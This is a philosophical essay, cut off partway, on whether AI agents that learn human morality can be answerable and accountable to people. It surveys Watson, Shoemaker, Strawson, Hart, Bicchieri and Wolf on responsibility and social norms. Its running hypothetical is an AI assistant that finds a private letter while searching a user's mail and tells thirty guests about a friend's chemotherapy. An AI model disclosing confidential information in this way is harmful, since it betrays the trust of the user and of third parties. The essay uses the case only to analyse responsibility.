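# Moral accountability for artificial agents: can a machine that learns human morality answer to humans?

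## What it means to be answerable for an act

An agent is morally accountable when others may hold it to a moral demand. They may blame the agent for flouting the demand, ask why it did so, and expect an apology or some repair. Adult humans are the ordinary case. They become accountable gradually, as they grow up among people who teach them a moral code (the moral norms that a community teaches, expects and enforces), blame them when they break it and want an explanation. Computer programs now act on people's behalf in matters that the same code covers, such as whether to repeat what someone said in private, and they learn from text in which people argue, gossip and instruct one another about right conduct. Could a program that had learned the code in this way answer to humans for breaking it, as one person answers to another? The first difficulty is that "answer" covers several relations,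 and an agent can stand in one of them without standing in the others.

An artificial agent is a software system or robot that pursues goals over several steps and acts on its surroundings. In 2026 it is usually a language model with tools and a memory. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A controlling program gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far. It treats some of the text the model produces as commands, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, and adds the results to the record. This cycle repeats until the task is complete. The memory is mostly stored text that the controlling program gives back to the model later. One model can serve many users at once, so it is not obvious whether "the agent" is the model, the running cycle with one user's records, or the product a company sells.

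Engineers call such systems autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that computer scientists use the word for the ability to carry out complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop, whereas in moral philosophy it can mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives. An assistant can plainly be autonomous in the engineering sense, but that doesn't show whether it is autonomous in the philosophical sense.

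### One broken confidence

Suppose Ruth is giving a birthday party and leaves the arrangements to an assistant of this sort, with access to her mail and calendar. While searching her mail for the guests' dietary needs, the assistant finds a letter from her friend Tom, who says he is seriously ill and asks her to tell nobody. It then writes to all thirty guests that dinner will be early and the food plain, because Tom is having chemotherapy. The message is accurate and kindly worded, but it reveals what Tom had asked Ruth to keep secret.

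The assistant is certainly responsible in the sense that it caused the disclosure, but this shows little about whether it is answerable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion but may be blameless. A young child can also cause harm without being responsible for it in any further sense. Ruth, who granted the access, and the company that built the assistant also contributed to the disclosure.

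Responsibility can also mean having a role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility because it concerns what someone in a given position has to see to. The invitations were the assistant's job, and discretion is arguably part of the job of anyone who handles another person's mail. But a thermostat is "responsible" for the temperature of a room in much the same way. A role determines what ought to happen, but not whether it makes sense to blame its occupant when it doesn't happen.

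Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. A statute might require the company to compensate Tom even if all its employees had been careful. A court could apply the statute without forming any view about the assistant.

The three remaining senses are in dispute. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own character or values. If the assistant would do the same across many similar cases, the message reveals a standing tendency to rank smooth arrangements above privacy, though calling that tendency one of the assistant's own values would take further argument. An agent is answerable for an act when others can properly ask for its reasons and it can give them. The assistant will certainly produce a fluent paragraph if Ruth asks, but the paragraph may not give the reasons on which it acted. An agent is accountable when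 others may hold it to a demand, by blame, sanction or a claim to repair. Tom would be assuming that the assistant is accountable if he were angry with the assistant itself, and not only with Ruth or the company.

### Watson's two faces and Shoemaker's three

Gary Watson drew the main distinction, between attributability and accountability, in a 1996 article, "Two Faces of Responsibility". He was replying to Susan Wolf, who had criticised theories on which a person is responsible for whatever flows from her "real self", roughly the values by which she governs her will. Wolf objected that such theories leave out how the self came to be as it is, and so support only a superficial judgement when a traumatic childhood has formed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson replied that Wolf had underrated attributability, since learning where somebody stands on questions of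 value is already a serious moral appraisal, and that her complaint was really about accountability. Accountability involves other people, who demand certain conduct and respond adversely when they do not get it. On Watson's test, as Levy states it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, someone is accountable for an act if others can fairly apply sanctions to her because of it.

Accountability therefore raises questions of fairness. Watson allowed that we might have to blame a person less if "squalid circumstances" had made it overwhelmingly hard for him to develop respect for the standards, even if the conduct was plainly his own. Upbringing matters on this view because people learn the standards through it. Accountability also requires someone to answer to. *Holding others responsible* takes up Watson's remark that responsibility is "triadic", meaning that a person is responsible *to*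 others *for* something. In the example, the assistant is responsible first to Tom, but Ruth also has a complaint, because the message broke her word. Knowing the assistant's dispositions, however fully, would not show whether it owed Tom anything.

David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that answerability is a separate conception of responsibility, and in a book four years later he gave each of the three conceptions its own object and emotions. Talbert's review of the book, also titled *Responsibility from the Margins* (2016), summarises the scheme. Attributability concerns an agent's character and attracts admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of her judgement and goes with pride and regret. An answerable agent can say why she did this *instead of* that, so she must be able to see the considerations favouring the alternative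 as reasons. Accountability concerns her regard for other people and attracts gratitude or anger. Someone who feels the kind of anger Shoemaker means demands that the offender take up the victim's point of view and acknowledge what happened from there. This anger makes sense only towards an offender with some capacity for empathy.

His evidence is that some people seem to have one of these capacities without another. A psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty, but he has great difficulty seeing other people's interests as reasons. This makes him a poor target both for criticism of his judgement and for anger meant to get him to acknowledge what he did. Some people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum may weigh reasons well but have trouble with empathy. Criticising the judgement of some adults with mild intellectual disabilities may be out of place, but it is fitting to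 demand that they feel what they have done. A scheme like this allows a mixed verdict on a machine. The assistant might give good comparative reasons for its wording and still not be a fit target for Tom's anger.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, argues that answerability is the only kind of responsibility, not one of three. On her view, an agent is responsible for whatever reflects her evaluative judgements, because others can intelligibly ask her to justify it. In one of Shoemaker's stories, George gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary despite her hints, until she is privately disappointed in him. In another, George has had several affairs and Martha swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker took Martha to be holding George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith changes the first story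 so that Martha finally loses her temper over the flowers. George and his conduct are unchanged, so her outburst cannot have given him a new kind of responsibility. For Smith, disappointment, resentment and reproach lie on one continuum, and the choice among them depends on the gravity of the failure, the relationship, and the critic's own moral standing.

Smith seems right that George's two failings differ in degree. Her argument is weaker against the cases in Shoemaker's later book, where the agents differ in what they are able to do rather than in how someone responds to them. If Smith is right, an AI assistant whose messages reflected judgements it could properly be asked to defend would be fully responsible, and the only open question would be what tone a complaint should take. If Shoemaker is right, the assistant could meet that condition and still not be accountable. Treating answerability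 and accountability as separate leaves room for either view, whereas merging them would assume that Smith is right.

### Resentment, excuse and exemption

Both sides of that argument are influenced by *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture that P. F. Strawson gave to the British Academy in May 1962. He tried to reconcile two views of determinism, which is roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including human choices. "Pessimists" thought that blame is unjustified if determinism is true. "Optimists" defended blame as an effective way of regulating behaviour. Strawson thought that the optimists had left out something vital, and that the pessimists had looked for it in metaphysics when it was plain in people's ordinary dealings with each other. He observed that if someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it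 out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I would not resent the accident.

Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, meaning responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do. We can also have similar attitudes on behalf of others and towards ourselves. Tom may resent the message, a guest may be indignant for him, and whoever sent it may feel guilty. All these attitudes rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of regard, and Strawson held that being prone to them is the same thing as making that demand. Those who can make moral demands on one another, and hold one another to them, form a moral community. In his view, even someone who is punished remains a member of that community, though one who has violated its demands.

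People respond to resentment with two kinds of plea, which Watson later named excuses and exemptions. An excuse ("he didn't know", "he was pushed") is about the act. The agent is still subject to the demand but, contrary to appearances, did not flout it. An exemption ("he's only a child") is about the agent, and means that the demand does not apply to him, for a while or for good. Ruth could defend her assistant to Tom either way. She might explain that the mail program had cut off the end of his letter, where he asked her to keep it to herself. That would be an excuse, and it would treat the assistant as something that could in principle have wronged him. Or she might tell him that the assistant is only software, which would be an exemption.

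Someone who accepts an exemption takes what Strawson called the objective attitude. One sees the other as a case for policy or treatment, and as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". One can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love towards the other, but not resentment or gratitude. One can talk to such a person, even negotiate with him, but at most pretend to reason with him. An owner treats a faulty assistant in much this way. She narrows its permissions, reports the fault or stops using it, and the developer retrains it.

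Strawson notes that people can take the objective attitude towards normal adults too, as a refuge from the strain of involvement, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity, though they cannot keep it up for long. So engineers treating a system as something to manage does not prove that it is exempt. Strawson also describes children as an intermediate case. They gradually become full objects of moral attitudes, and their parents' treatment of them is a compromise that shifts as they do, so accountability can evidently come by degrees.

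On Watson's interpretation of Strawson, the practice of holding people responsible explains what being responsible is, rather than the other way around. A community that came to resent its software would then make the software accountable by doing so, which answers the question about machines too easily. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that this would put any group's practice beyond criticism. R. Jay Wallace's version avoids this problem. On his account, facts about responsibility depend on the practice, but the practice includes a commitment to fairness, and its participants can get particular cases wrong by that standard. Strawson himself allowed ample criticism within the practice but denied that the practice as a whole needs a justification from outside. If Wallace is right, Tom's anger at the assistant is no evidence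 that the assistant is accountable, and one has to ask whether it meets the conditions that make such anger fair. Strawson traced attitudes such as resentment to human nature as well as to membership of human communities, and he did not consider a community member without that nature.

### Accountability to a forum

Scholars of government define accountability without reference to resentment or guilt. On the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an actor is accountable to a forum if it has an obligation to tell the forum what it did and why that was right, the forum can question it and judge its answers, and it may then face consequences. The actor can be a ministry. A parliamentary committee can summon its officials, hear their account, reject it and recommend a smaller budget.

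If the assistant is the actor and Ruth is the forum, the definition seems half satisfied. She can ask why it sent the message, judge the reply and cut off its access to her mail. The words "obligation" and "face" are harder to apply. Software that returns an explanation whenever a user types a question may have only a function where an official has a duty, and facing a consequence seems to involve more than having one's settings changed. A ministry has no feelings either, but it contains people who owe the explanation and care about the budget. The company that sells the assistant also contains such people, so it can easily be an actor in Bovens's sense. However, its staff may have had no way to foresee the message. Tom may then have run into a responsibility gap, a harm that a machine causes and for which it seems unfair to blame any human.

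*Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on Watson, argues that whoever holds someone answerable must be ready to listen to the answer, and must consider that person's capacities at the time of the questioning as well as at the time of the act. A person's capacities are usually the same at both times, but software's may differ, since the company may have replaced the model between the act and the complaint.

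### The argument for machine accountability

Whether a machine can be responsible is a separate question from how people ought to treat it. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A moral patient has a claim to moral concern for its own sake. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, and most people would put a dog in the same position. It is at least conceivable that something could be an agent without being a patient, if it understood and followed moral demands but had no welfare to harm. Showing that machines can or cannot feel would therefore not by itself settle whether they can be accountable. The two questions are still connected, because it is unclear what could count as a sanction for an agent with nothing to lose.

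The case for machine accountability starts from what philosophers call normative competence, the ability to grasp moral reasons, apply them to new cases and govern one's conduct by them. People need this competence to understand the demand for acknowledgement that Shoemaker finds in anger and the demand for justification that Smith finds in criticism, and several of Strawson's exemptions cover people who cannot understand such demands. Newborn children lack it. If teaching, correction and blame produce it in them, then it has causes, and engineers might be able to produce it in a machine by other means. That possibility is worth taking seriously, but the argument does not show that anyone has done it.

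The conclusion follows only if the ability is *enough* for accountability. Someone who thinks it merely necessary, and who holds that an accountable agent must also be able to suffer under blame, or to share a life with those who do the blaming, can grant everything about learning and still refuse the last step. The argument is also about what some machine could be, so it may succeed even if Ruth's assistant falls well short. It runs as follows:

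1. Accountability belongs to agents who can grasp a community's moral code and answer to its demands.
2. People acquire this ability through social learning and enforcement.
3. A machine could acquire the same ability.
4. So a machine could be accountable to humans.

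## What a moral code is, and how it differs from law and custom

The first premise concerns a community's moral code, which consists of norms. Ruth and her friends, for example, share the norm that if somebody tells you something private and asks you to keep it to yourself, you don't repeat it. Roughly, a social norm is a shared rule of conduct that people maintain by expecting one another to follow it and by approving or disapproving of what others do. Philosophers and social scientists have tried to define norms more exactly, and three of their definitions differ over how much must go on in an agent's mind for it to follow one.

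### Three definitions of a social norm

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart began his account in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by distinguishing habits from rules. Most people in a town may go to the cinema on Thursdays, but nobody reproaches a neighbour who stays at home, whereas a man who keeps his hat on in church does get reproached. For Hart, a group has a social rule when its members mostly conform, criticise those who don't, and regard the lapse itself as a good reason for the criticism. Enough of them must treat the pattern as a standard for everyone, themselves included, and use words like "ought" and "wrong" when they talk about it. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law*, he thought that what counts as law ultimately depends on higher-order rules that officials accept in this way.

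Someone can know a rule thoroughly without taking the internal point of view. Hart imagined an observer who watches traffic and learns that cars will probably stop when the light turns red, while the drivers treat the light as a reason to stop. Similarly, an outsider with enough data could predict how often friends keep secrets, and what happens to those who don't, without thinking that anyone ought to keep one. A person who keeps a secret only to avoid an argument doesn't accept the rule either. Hart allowed for such people, since a rule survives as long as enough others accept it.

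Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a norm by the beliefs and preferences of individuals. Take a rule R and a type of situation S in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in a population if enough people in that population meet two conditions. First, they know that R exists and applies in S, which Bicchieri calls contingency. Second, they prefer to conform to R on the condition that they believe enough other people conform (an empirical expectation) and enough other people expect them to conform (a normative expectation). Some people conform only if they also think the others want them to and may reward or punish them.

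Ruth knows the rule about confidences and knows that it applies to Tom's letter, but not to an item in the local paper. She has seen her friends keep secrets, and she believes they think she should too. If she keeps quiet because of these beliefs, and would stop keeping secrets if she found that her friends repeated everything they heard, she is following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Her neighbours also all wear coats in winter and would be surprised if she didn't, but she would wear hers whatever they did, so wearing it isn't following a social norm.

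Bicchieri illustrates the effect of a norm with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose that Ruth and Tom each hold a secret of the other's and could get some advantage from telling it. With Bicchieri's payoffs, Ruth's options look like this:

| Outcome | Payoff to Ruth, Tom | Ruth's ranking if she wants only her own payoff | Ruth's ranking if she follows the norm |
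|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the secret | 3, 3 | second | best |
| Ruth tells, Tom keeps | 4, 0 | best | third |
| Both tell | 1, 1 | third | second |
| Ruth keeps, Tom tells | 0, 4 | worst | worst |

In the third column Ruth does better by telling, whatever Tom does, while in the last column she does better by doing what Tom does. If both of them have the preferences in the last column, mutual discretion and mutual gossip are both stable, because neither person gains by changing alone. The norm of discretion therefore depends on their expectations of each other, and it can collapse if they stop expecting discretion.

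A norm can also exist without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would be obliged to return. They never broke the norm of reciprocity, but they arranged their lives to avoid situations where it would apply.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, model a person as a pattern-completer, who continues a situation from what came before much as a language model continues a text. Their basic unit is the convention, which they define, without reference to acceptance or preference, as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers answer the telephone with "hello" because others do, though another word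 would work as well.

The formal test for this is an imaginary edit of memory. Let p(a | o, m) be the probability that an actor with memory m does a on observing o. Rewrite the memory so that, wherever somebody responded to o by doing a, they did something else, a′, and call the result m′. The actor is sensitive to convention if two things hold:

p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

p(a | o, m′) < p(a′ | o, m′)

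The edit makes the old behaviour less likely than before and less likely than the new behaviour. If all of someone's memories of "hello" became memories of "duck duck duck", she would begin to greet people with "duck duck duck". The scope of a convention is the set of people who reproduce it. This can be as small as a pair of friends or as large as a whole society, in which case the convention is called "generic".

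Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. An actor is sensitive to sanctions if remembering that someone disapproved of an act makes the actor less likely to do it. The disapproval can be aimed at somebody else, which is why people learn norms so well from gossip. Conduct is normative when a convention of sanctioning with generic scope encourages it or discourages the alternative. People who have never met Tom would disapprove of a guest who read his letter aloud, partly because they have heard others disapprove in similar cases.

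Ruth and Tom might also have a long-standing understanding that "tell nobody" doesn't include Ruth's husband. Leibo and colleagues do not count this as a norm, because it rests on the history of one friendship, but it still determines what is appropriate between them. A newcomer who knew the general norm could still get this wrong. Much of the general norm is also hard to put into words. For example, nobody can state exactly how serious an illness has to be before a friend should keep it quiet without being asked. Leibo and colleagues call such norms implicit and think people apply them by recognition.

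A language model with a stored memory could easily satisfy this third definition. If records of people scolding those who betray secrets make it less likely to betray one, it is sensitive to sanctions. Bicchieri's definition is harder to satisfy because it involves beliefs about what other people believe one ought to do. But she treats beliefs and desires as dispositions that need not be conscious, so a machine might conceivably have them. Hart's internal point of view is the most demanding of the three and the closest to accountability. Tom's complaint presupposes that whoever revealed his illness could have treated his request as a standard to live up to, and someone who can only predict that people will be cross has not yet understood that complaint.

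Bicchieri comes close to Hart when she lists people's motives for conforming. Some fear punishment and some want to please, but others accept that what people expect of them is legitimate. She argues that guilt and resentment make sense only when a legitimate expectation has been violated. For example, she says it would be irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer, but reasonable to resent the seller who should have known about the defect. This seems right about a computer that merely breaks down, but it doesn't settle whether it would make sense to resent a machine that recognised the expectation and disregarded it.

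### Morality and law

A moral norm and a law can forbid the same act. A statute on health records, for example, might well cover what the assistant did with Tom's letter. Hart suggested four features that distinguish morality from law, and the rule about confidences has all four.

He began with the importance of moral rules. People keep them even when this requires some sacrifice, and think that much would be lost if everyone stopped, whereas a law that nobody cares about remains law until someone repeals it. Moral rules also can't be changed deliberately. Parliament can repeal a statute from 1 January, but it can't make it all right to betray a friend from that date. Moral offences must also be voluntary, so a person who took every care and could not have helped what she did has a complete moral excuse, though the law sometimes holds such people liable anyway. The last feature is the form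 of pressure. Legal pressure typically consists of threats, while moral pressure relies largely on reminders ("he asked you not to"), which work on people who already respect the rule and will feel guilty about breaking it.

In *Morality, Law and Conflicting Reasons for Action*, Cane (2012) denies that any of these features clearly separates law from morality. Criminal courts usually give great weight to fault, and many people obey the law out of respect for it. Law also doesn't need a state to threaten those who break it. Leibo and colleagues describe medieval Iceland, where courts decided cases but the injured party had to collect the fine himself or sell the right to somebody strong enough to do it.

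The distinction that holds up best in these cases is that moral rules, unlike laws, can't be changed by deliberate decision. Leibo and colleagues also follow Hart in distinguishing law by its procedures for deliberately changing rules. By this measure, the written instructions a company gives its assistant resemble law more than morality. The company can rewrite them overnight, but if it deleted a line about private letters, Tom would still have the same complaint.

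### Moral rules and conventions

Besides laws, a community has many rules about dress, table manners and forms of address. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a test to show whether people judge these differently from moral rules. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had held that young children do not, and that they think of wrong conduct as roughly what adults forbid or punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the procedure. An experimenter tells a child a short story about a familiar misdeed, such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher or principal said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. Finally, the experimenter asks the child to explain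 the answers.

The experimenter classes a judgement as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say, and as conventional if the child thinks it depends on the rule and the place. Over about a decade of studies, children answered much as Turiel had predicted. They judged hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things to be wrong regardless of the rules, usually because of the harm. They thought chewing gum in class was wrong only where a rule forbade it, and gave as reasons what people expected or what the teacher had said. Most children drew the distinction by age four.

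Turiel concluded that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights. Other psychologists, including Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt, objected that people in many non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of offences as moral. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged the definition on different grounds in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). Earlier studies had relied on playground harms, so Kelly and his colleagues gave adults stories about harsher ones. In one, a ship's officer whips a sailor, either recently or three hundred years ago when the practice was common. In another, military instructors hurt their trainees, with or without permission from above. Participants were more willing to accept the harmful act when it lay in the past or when an authority had allowed it, although neither should matter on Turiel's account. Stich went further in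 *The definition of morality*, a lecture on Canal-U, concluding that the test reveals nothing of interest about what morality is.

Tom's secret is also a mixed case. Most people would probably say the assistant's message was wrong even if the company's policy permitted it. But convention seems to determine part of what the moral rule forbids. What counts as private differs between countries and even families, and a hospital can authorise a nurse to tell a colleague what she couldn't tell a neighbour.

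Southwood's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* locates the difference between moral and conventional judgements in what grounds them, and in particular in the role that social practices play. Two guests may both condemn the message, one because people round here don't discuss illness at parties and the other because the news was Tom's to tell. On this view, only the first guest's judgement is conventional. We would therefore need an agent's reasons as well as its verdicts to find out which kind of judgement it is making.

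Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that moral judgement is a distinct kind of judgement. If he is right, a moral code has no sharp boundary, though it may still have clear central cases. Either way, according to the encyclopedia, a test like Turiel's can show at most that a judgement is moral rather than, say, legal or aesthetic, not that it is correct.

### Is morality only the local code?

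Perhaps there is nothing further for a moral judgement to be correct about. Leibo and colleagues come close to this view in explaining what people add by calling a norm moral. On their account, someone who announces that something is moral asserts that the community approves of it and disapproves of its opposite, and the announcement itself works as a sanction on those who hear it. The speaker also claims that the norm takes precedence over other norms and applies very widely. This account fits much moral talk, including most gossip.

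The view that moral claims only report the local code fits reformers badly. Until 1967 sex between men was a crime in England, and the accepted morality condemned it. In the debate over changing the law, Hart opposed the judge Patrick Devlin, who defended using the criminal law to enforce the shared morality. Cuypers (2024), in *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality*, explains that both sides relied on Hart's distinction between positive morality, "the morality actually accepted and shared by a given social group", and critical morality, the general principles by which people criticise institutions, including positive morality. Someone who said in 1957 that there was nothing wrong with two men sleeping together was not making a mistake about English opinion. On the view that moral claims only report the local code, though, her claim was false and became true later because enough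 people had come to agree with her. This reverses the order, since at least some of them came to agree because they thought she was right.

A defender of the local-code view can reply that the reformer speaks for a different or future community, or that she is trying to change the pattern of sanctions rather than report a fact. Leibo and colleagues say that norms change through collective action, and that demands for reform often come from people's sense of who they are. This helps explain how reformers succeed, but it does not distinguish reform from corruption, because a community that becomes cruel also changes its pattern of sanctions.

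A settled but wicked code makes the difficulty sharper. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that slave societies thought slavery appropriate. They deny that "appropriate" can simply mean "morally good", but they decline to judge from an objective "view from nowhere". Suppose Ruth lives in a town where the authorities take away the seriously ill and everybody expects neighbours to report them. Ruth hides Tom's letter, but her assistant finds it and informs thirty people. By the local code, the assistant has behaved well and Ruth has something to answer for, which is very hard to believe.

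A community's code may not match what its members think. Bicchieri describes how women may all wear a veil that most of them dislike, because each thinks the others wear it out of conviction. An agent that learned this code only from the women's behavior would learn a rule that few of them believed in.

P. F. Strawson's *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961) separates two things that people call ethics. One is the many incompatible ideals of a good life, such as the soldier's or the hermit's, which can move a person without binding anyone else. The other is social morality, the rules that members of a community can demand each other follow. He argued that no society could exist unless its members fairly regularly met some such demands. The rules vary enormously, but every society needs some form of mutual aid, some restraint on injury, and some honesty and justice.

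Hart held a similar view. In *Laws and Morals*, he wrote that the natural-law tradition, despite its theology, contained "certain elementary truths". He traced them to plain facts about people, such as that they can easily hurt one another and that none is strong enough to dominate the rest for long. But he didn't conclude that a society needs every rule it happens to have. If a society were identical with its whole shared morality, as one reading of Devlin implies, any change in its morals would destroy it and put another in its place.

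Strawson's minimum answers part of the objection, because it gives critics of a code something to appeal to other than another local custom. The region of ideals also leaves room for a reformer whom nobody yet agrees with. But slave-owners can honour their obligations to each other and treat everyone else as property, so a society can meet the minimum and still be monstrous. Strawson's partial reply is that a person has reason to acknowledge a system of demands only if some of the demands it makes on others serve his own interests. A slave whom the system only burdens is coerced and owes it nothing, though this doesn't show that the owners are breaking any of their own rules. The reply also raises an awkward question about machines, because the assistant would be bound to keep other people's secrets while having none of its own for anyone to keep.

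The first premise of the argument for machine accountability requires only that communities have codes definite enough to learn, and that an accountable agent can treat their demands as standards. It doesn't require the claim that morality is only the local code, and the argument is better without that claim. If the claim were true, a system that perfectly reproduced its community's verdicts would understand all of morality, and in the town of informers it would inform. An accountable agent doesn't have to be a reformer, since most people we hold accountable never challenge a norm. But they can usually follow a challenge when someone else makes one, and see why "everyone here does it" might not be a good enough answer. If grasping a moral code includes that ability, a machine has to learn more than what the people around it approve of.

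## Whether responsibility requires understanding the code

We can test the first premise on people, because they differ considerably in how well they understand the moral code and can answer to it. Suppose Ruth's brother had read the letter and told her guests about Tom's chemotherapy because he thought the news would make him seem interesting. Tom would have good reason to be angry with him. If Ruth's four-year-old son had told them instead, Tom might be upset, but it would be odd to resent the boy.

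According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists place two conditions on responsibility. The agent must have the right sort of control over her actions, and she must know certain things, including what she is doing and the moral reasons that bear on it. The boy chose to speak and knew what he was telling people, but presumably he didn't understand why he should have kept quiet.

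### Grasping reasons and acting on them

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace divided normative competence into the ability to grasp and apply moral reasons and the ability to govern one's conduct by them. Someone can have both abilities without using them, as a pianist can still play the piano even though she is asleep and not playing. Ruth's brother could have seen that the news was private and held his tongue, so it is fair to blame him for doing neither. Wallace thinks that holding people responsible commits us to treating them fairly, and it would be unfair to blame someone without these abilities because he could have met a moral demand only by luck.

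John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described a similar competence in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) as responsiveness to reasons. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, an essay on the Brains blog, summarises its two parts. An agent is receptive if she can recognise that certain considerations count for or against an action, and reactive if she can, at least in normal circumstances, regulate her behaviour accordingly.

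Fischer and Ravizza set a much higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. They ask how the process that led to the act, such as the agent's ordinary deliberation, would have worked in other circumstances. The reasons the agent would have recognized through that process must form an intelligible pattern and include some moral ones. A man who saw a £50 fine as a reason to keep a secret, but couldn't see why a £500 fine was one too, would fail. For reactivity, it is enough that in some possible situation the same process would have led the agent to act differently because he had sufficient reason to. They thought that someone who can act on one reason against his inclinations can act on any. Alfred Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic who would leave his house if it were on fire but can't leave it for his daughter's wedding. The man meets the standard for reactivity, yet it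 seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding.

### JoJo and the M'Naghten rule

Someone can also understand a code thoroughly and live by it when the code itself is vicious. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. His father gives him a special education and keeps him at his side, and JoJo grows up to admire and copy him. As an adult, he sends people to prison or the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he reflects on his values he approves of them. He is fully responsible on the "real self" theories Wolf criticises. She thinks he isn't, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

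Wolf argued that people can be responsible without having created their own characters, which nobody can do. She thought sanity was enough, if it includes the ability to recognise right and wrong as well as the facts. None of us chose our upbringing, but most upbringings leave people able to notice and correct their moral mistakes.

Wolf expected her readers to share her verdict on JoJo. David Faraci and David Shoemaker's *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) presented experimental data on people's untutored reactions to the case, and the data did not seem to support her. This is a problem for Wolf but hardly refutes her. People may not accept the stipulation that JoJo *cannot* see what is wrong with torture, because it is hard to believe of a man who hears the screams. Wolf suggested, more tentatively, that similar ignorance might reduce the responsibility of slave-owners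 in the 1850s. But many slave-owners had heard the case against slavery and had strong motives for not listening to it. If we excuse everyone whose society taught a bad code, we treat people who found it convenient not to question the code as if they had been unable to.

Wolf took her idea of sanity from criminal law. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed the Tories were persecuting him, shot and killed the prime minister's private secretary. A jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that insanity is a defence if a disease of the mind so affected the defendant's reason that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong.

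The judges left unclear whether "wrong" meant illegal or immoral. In *R v Windle* (1952), the defendant had given his wife a fatal dose of aspirin and told the police he supposed they would hang him for it. The English Court of Criminal Appeal held that "wrong" meant contrary to law, so his remark counted against him. That year, the High Court of Australia refused to follow this ruling and asked instead whether a defendant could know that ordinary people would think the act wrong.

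Neither court would be likely to excuse JoJo, because he has no disease of the mind and could probably predict what ordinary people think of torture. Both versions of the rule concern what the defendant knew about a prohibition, and neither requires him to see any reason for it. Lawyers have good reason to prefer such a test, since a court has to judge a stranger from evidence, but that doesn't show that moral responsibility requires nothing more.

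The M'Naghten rule also leaves out control. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962) added it by excusing a mentally ill defendant who lacks substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct is wrong or to conform to the law. These two capacities correspond fairly closely to Wallace's two powers. The code denies the defence to anyone whose abnormality appears only as repeated criminal or antisocial conduct, which makes the defence very hard for a psychopath to use.

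### Children

Children develop normative competence gradually. Most four-year-olds can pass Turiel's test of moral and conventional rules, but the philosopher Shaun Nichols points out that children don't understand complex emotions like guilt until around seven. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used this gap to argue against Allan Gibbard's theory that an act is wrong if it would be rational for the agent to feel guilty about it and for others to resent it. If four-year-olds already make moral judgements, Nichols argued, those judgements can't be about guilt.

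Nichols may credit young children with too much moral understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker gave children moral and conventional misdeeds that seemed equally serious to them, the children no longer told the two apart. Perhaps many four-year-olds who pass the usual test notice that hitting is worse than chewing gum but don't yet understand that it is wrong in a different way.

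A five-year-old can know that she mustn't hit but have little idea what an apology is for. Her parents can reasonably tell her off for hitting her brother, because she can see that it hurt him. If she calls her grandmother fat, they will probably explain instead of scolding her. Ruth's son is responsible for some things, to a limited degree, but not yet for keeping a secret about an illness. English law used to allow for such partial competence. Until Parliament abolished the requirement in 1998, prosecutors had to prove that a child between ten and fourteen knew his act was seriously wrong and not merely naughty. A ten-year-old now faces the ordinary rules on guilt, even though moral understanding develops gradually.

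### What psychopaths know

Young children who don't understand moral reasons are also immature in most other ways. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and a lack of remorse, which psychologists usually diagnose with a checklist devised by Robert Hare. Psychopaths typically reason normally and know the prevailing rules. If they nonetheless fail to understand moral reasons, they are the best human test of whether responsibility requires that understanding.

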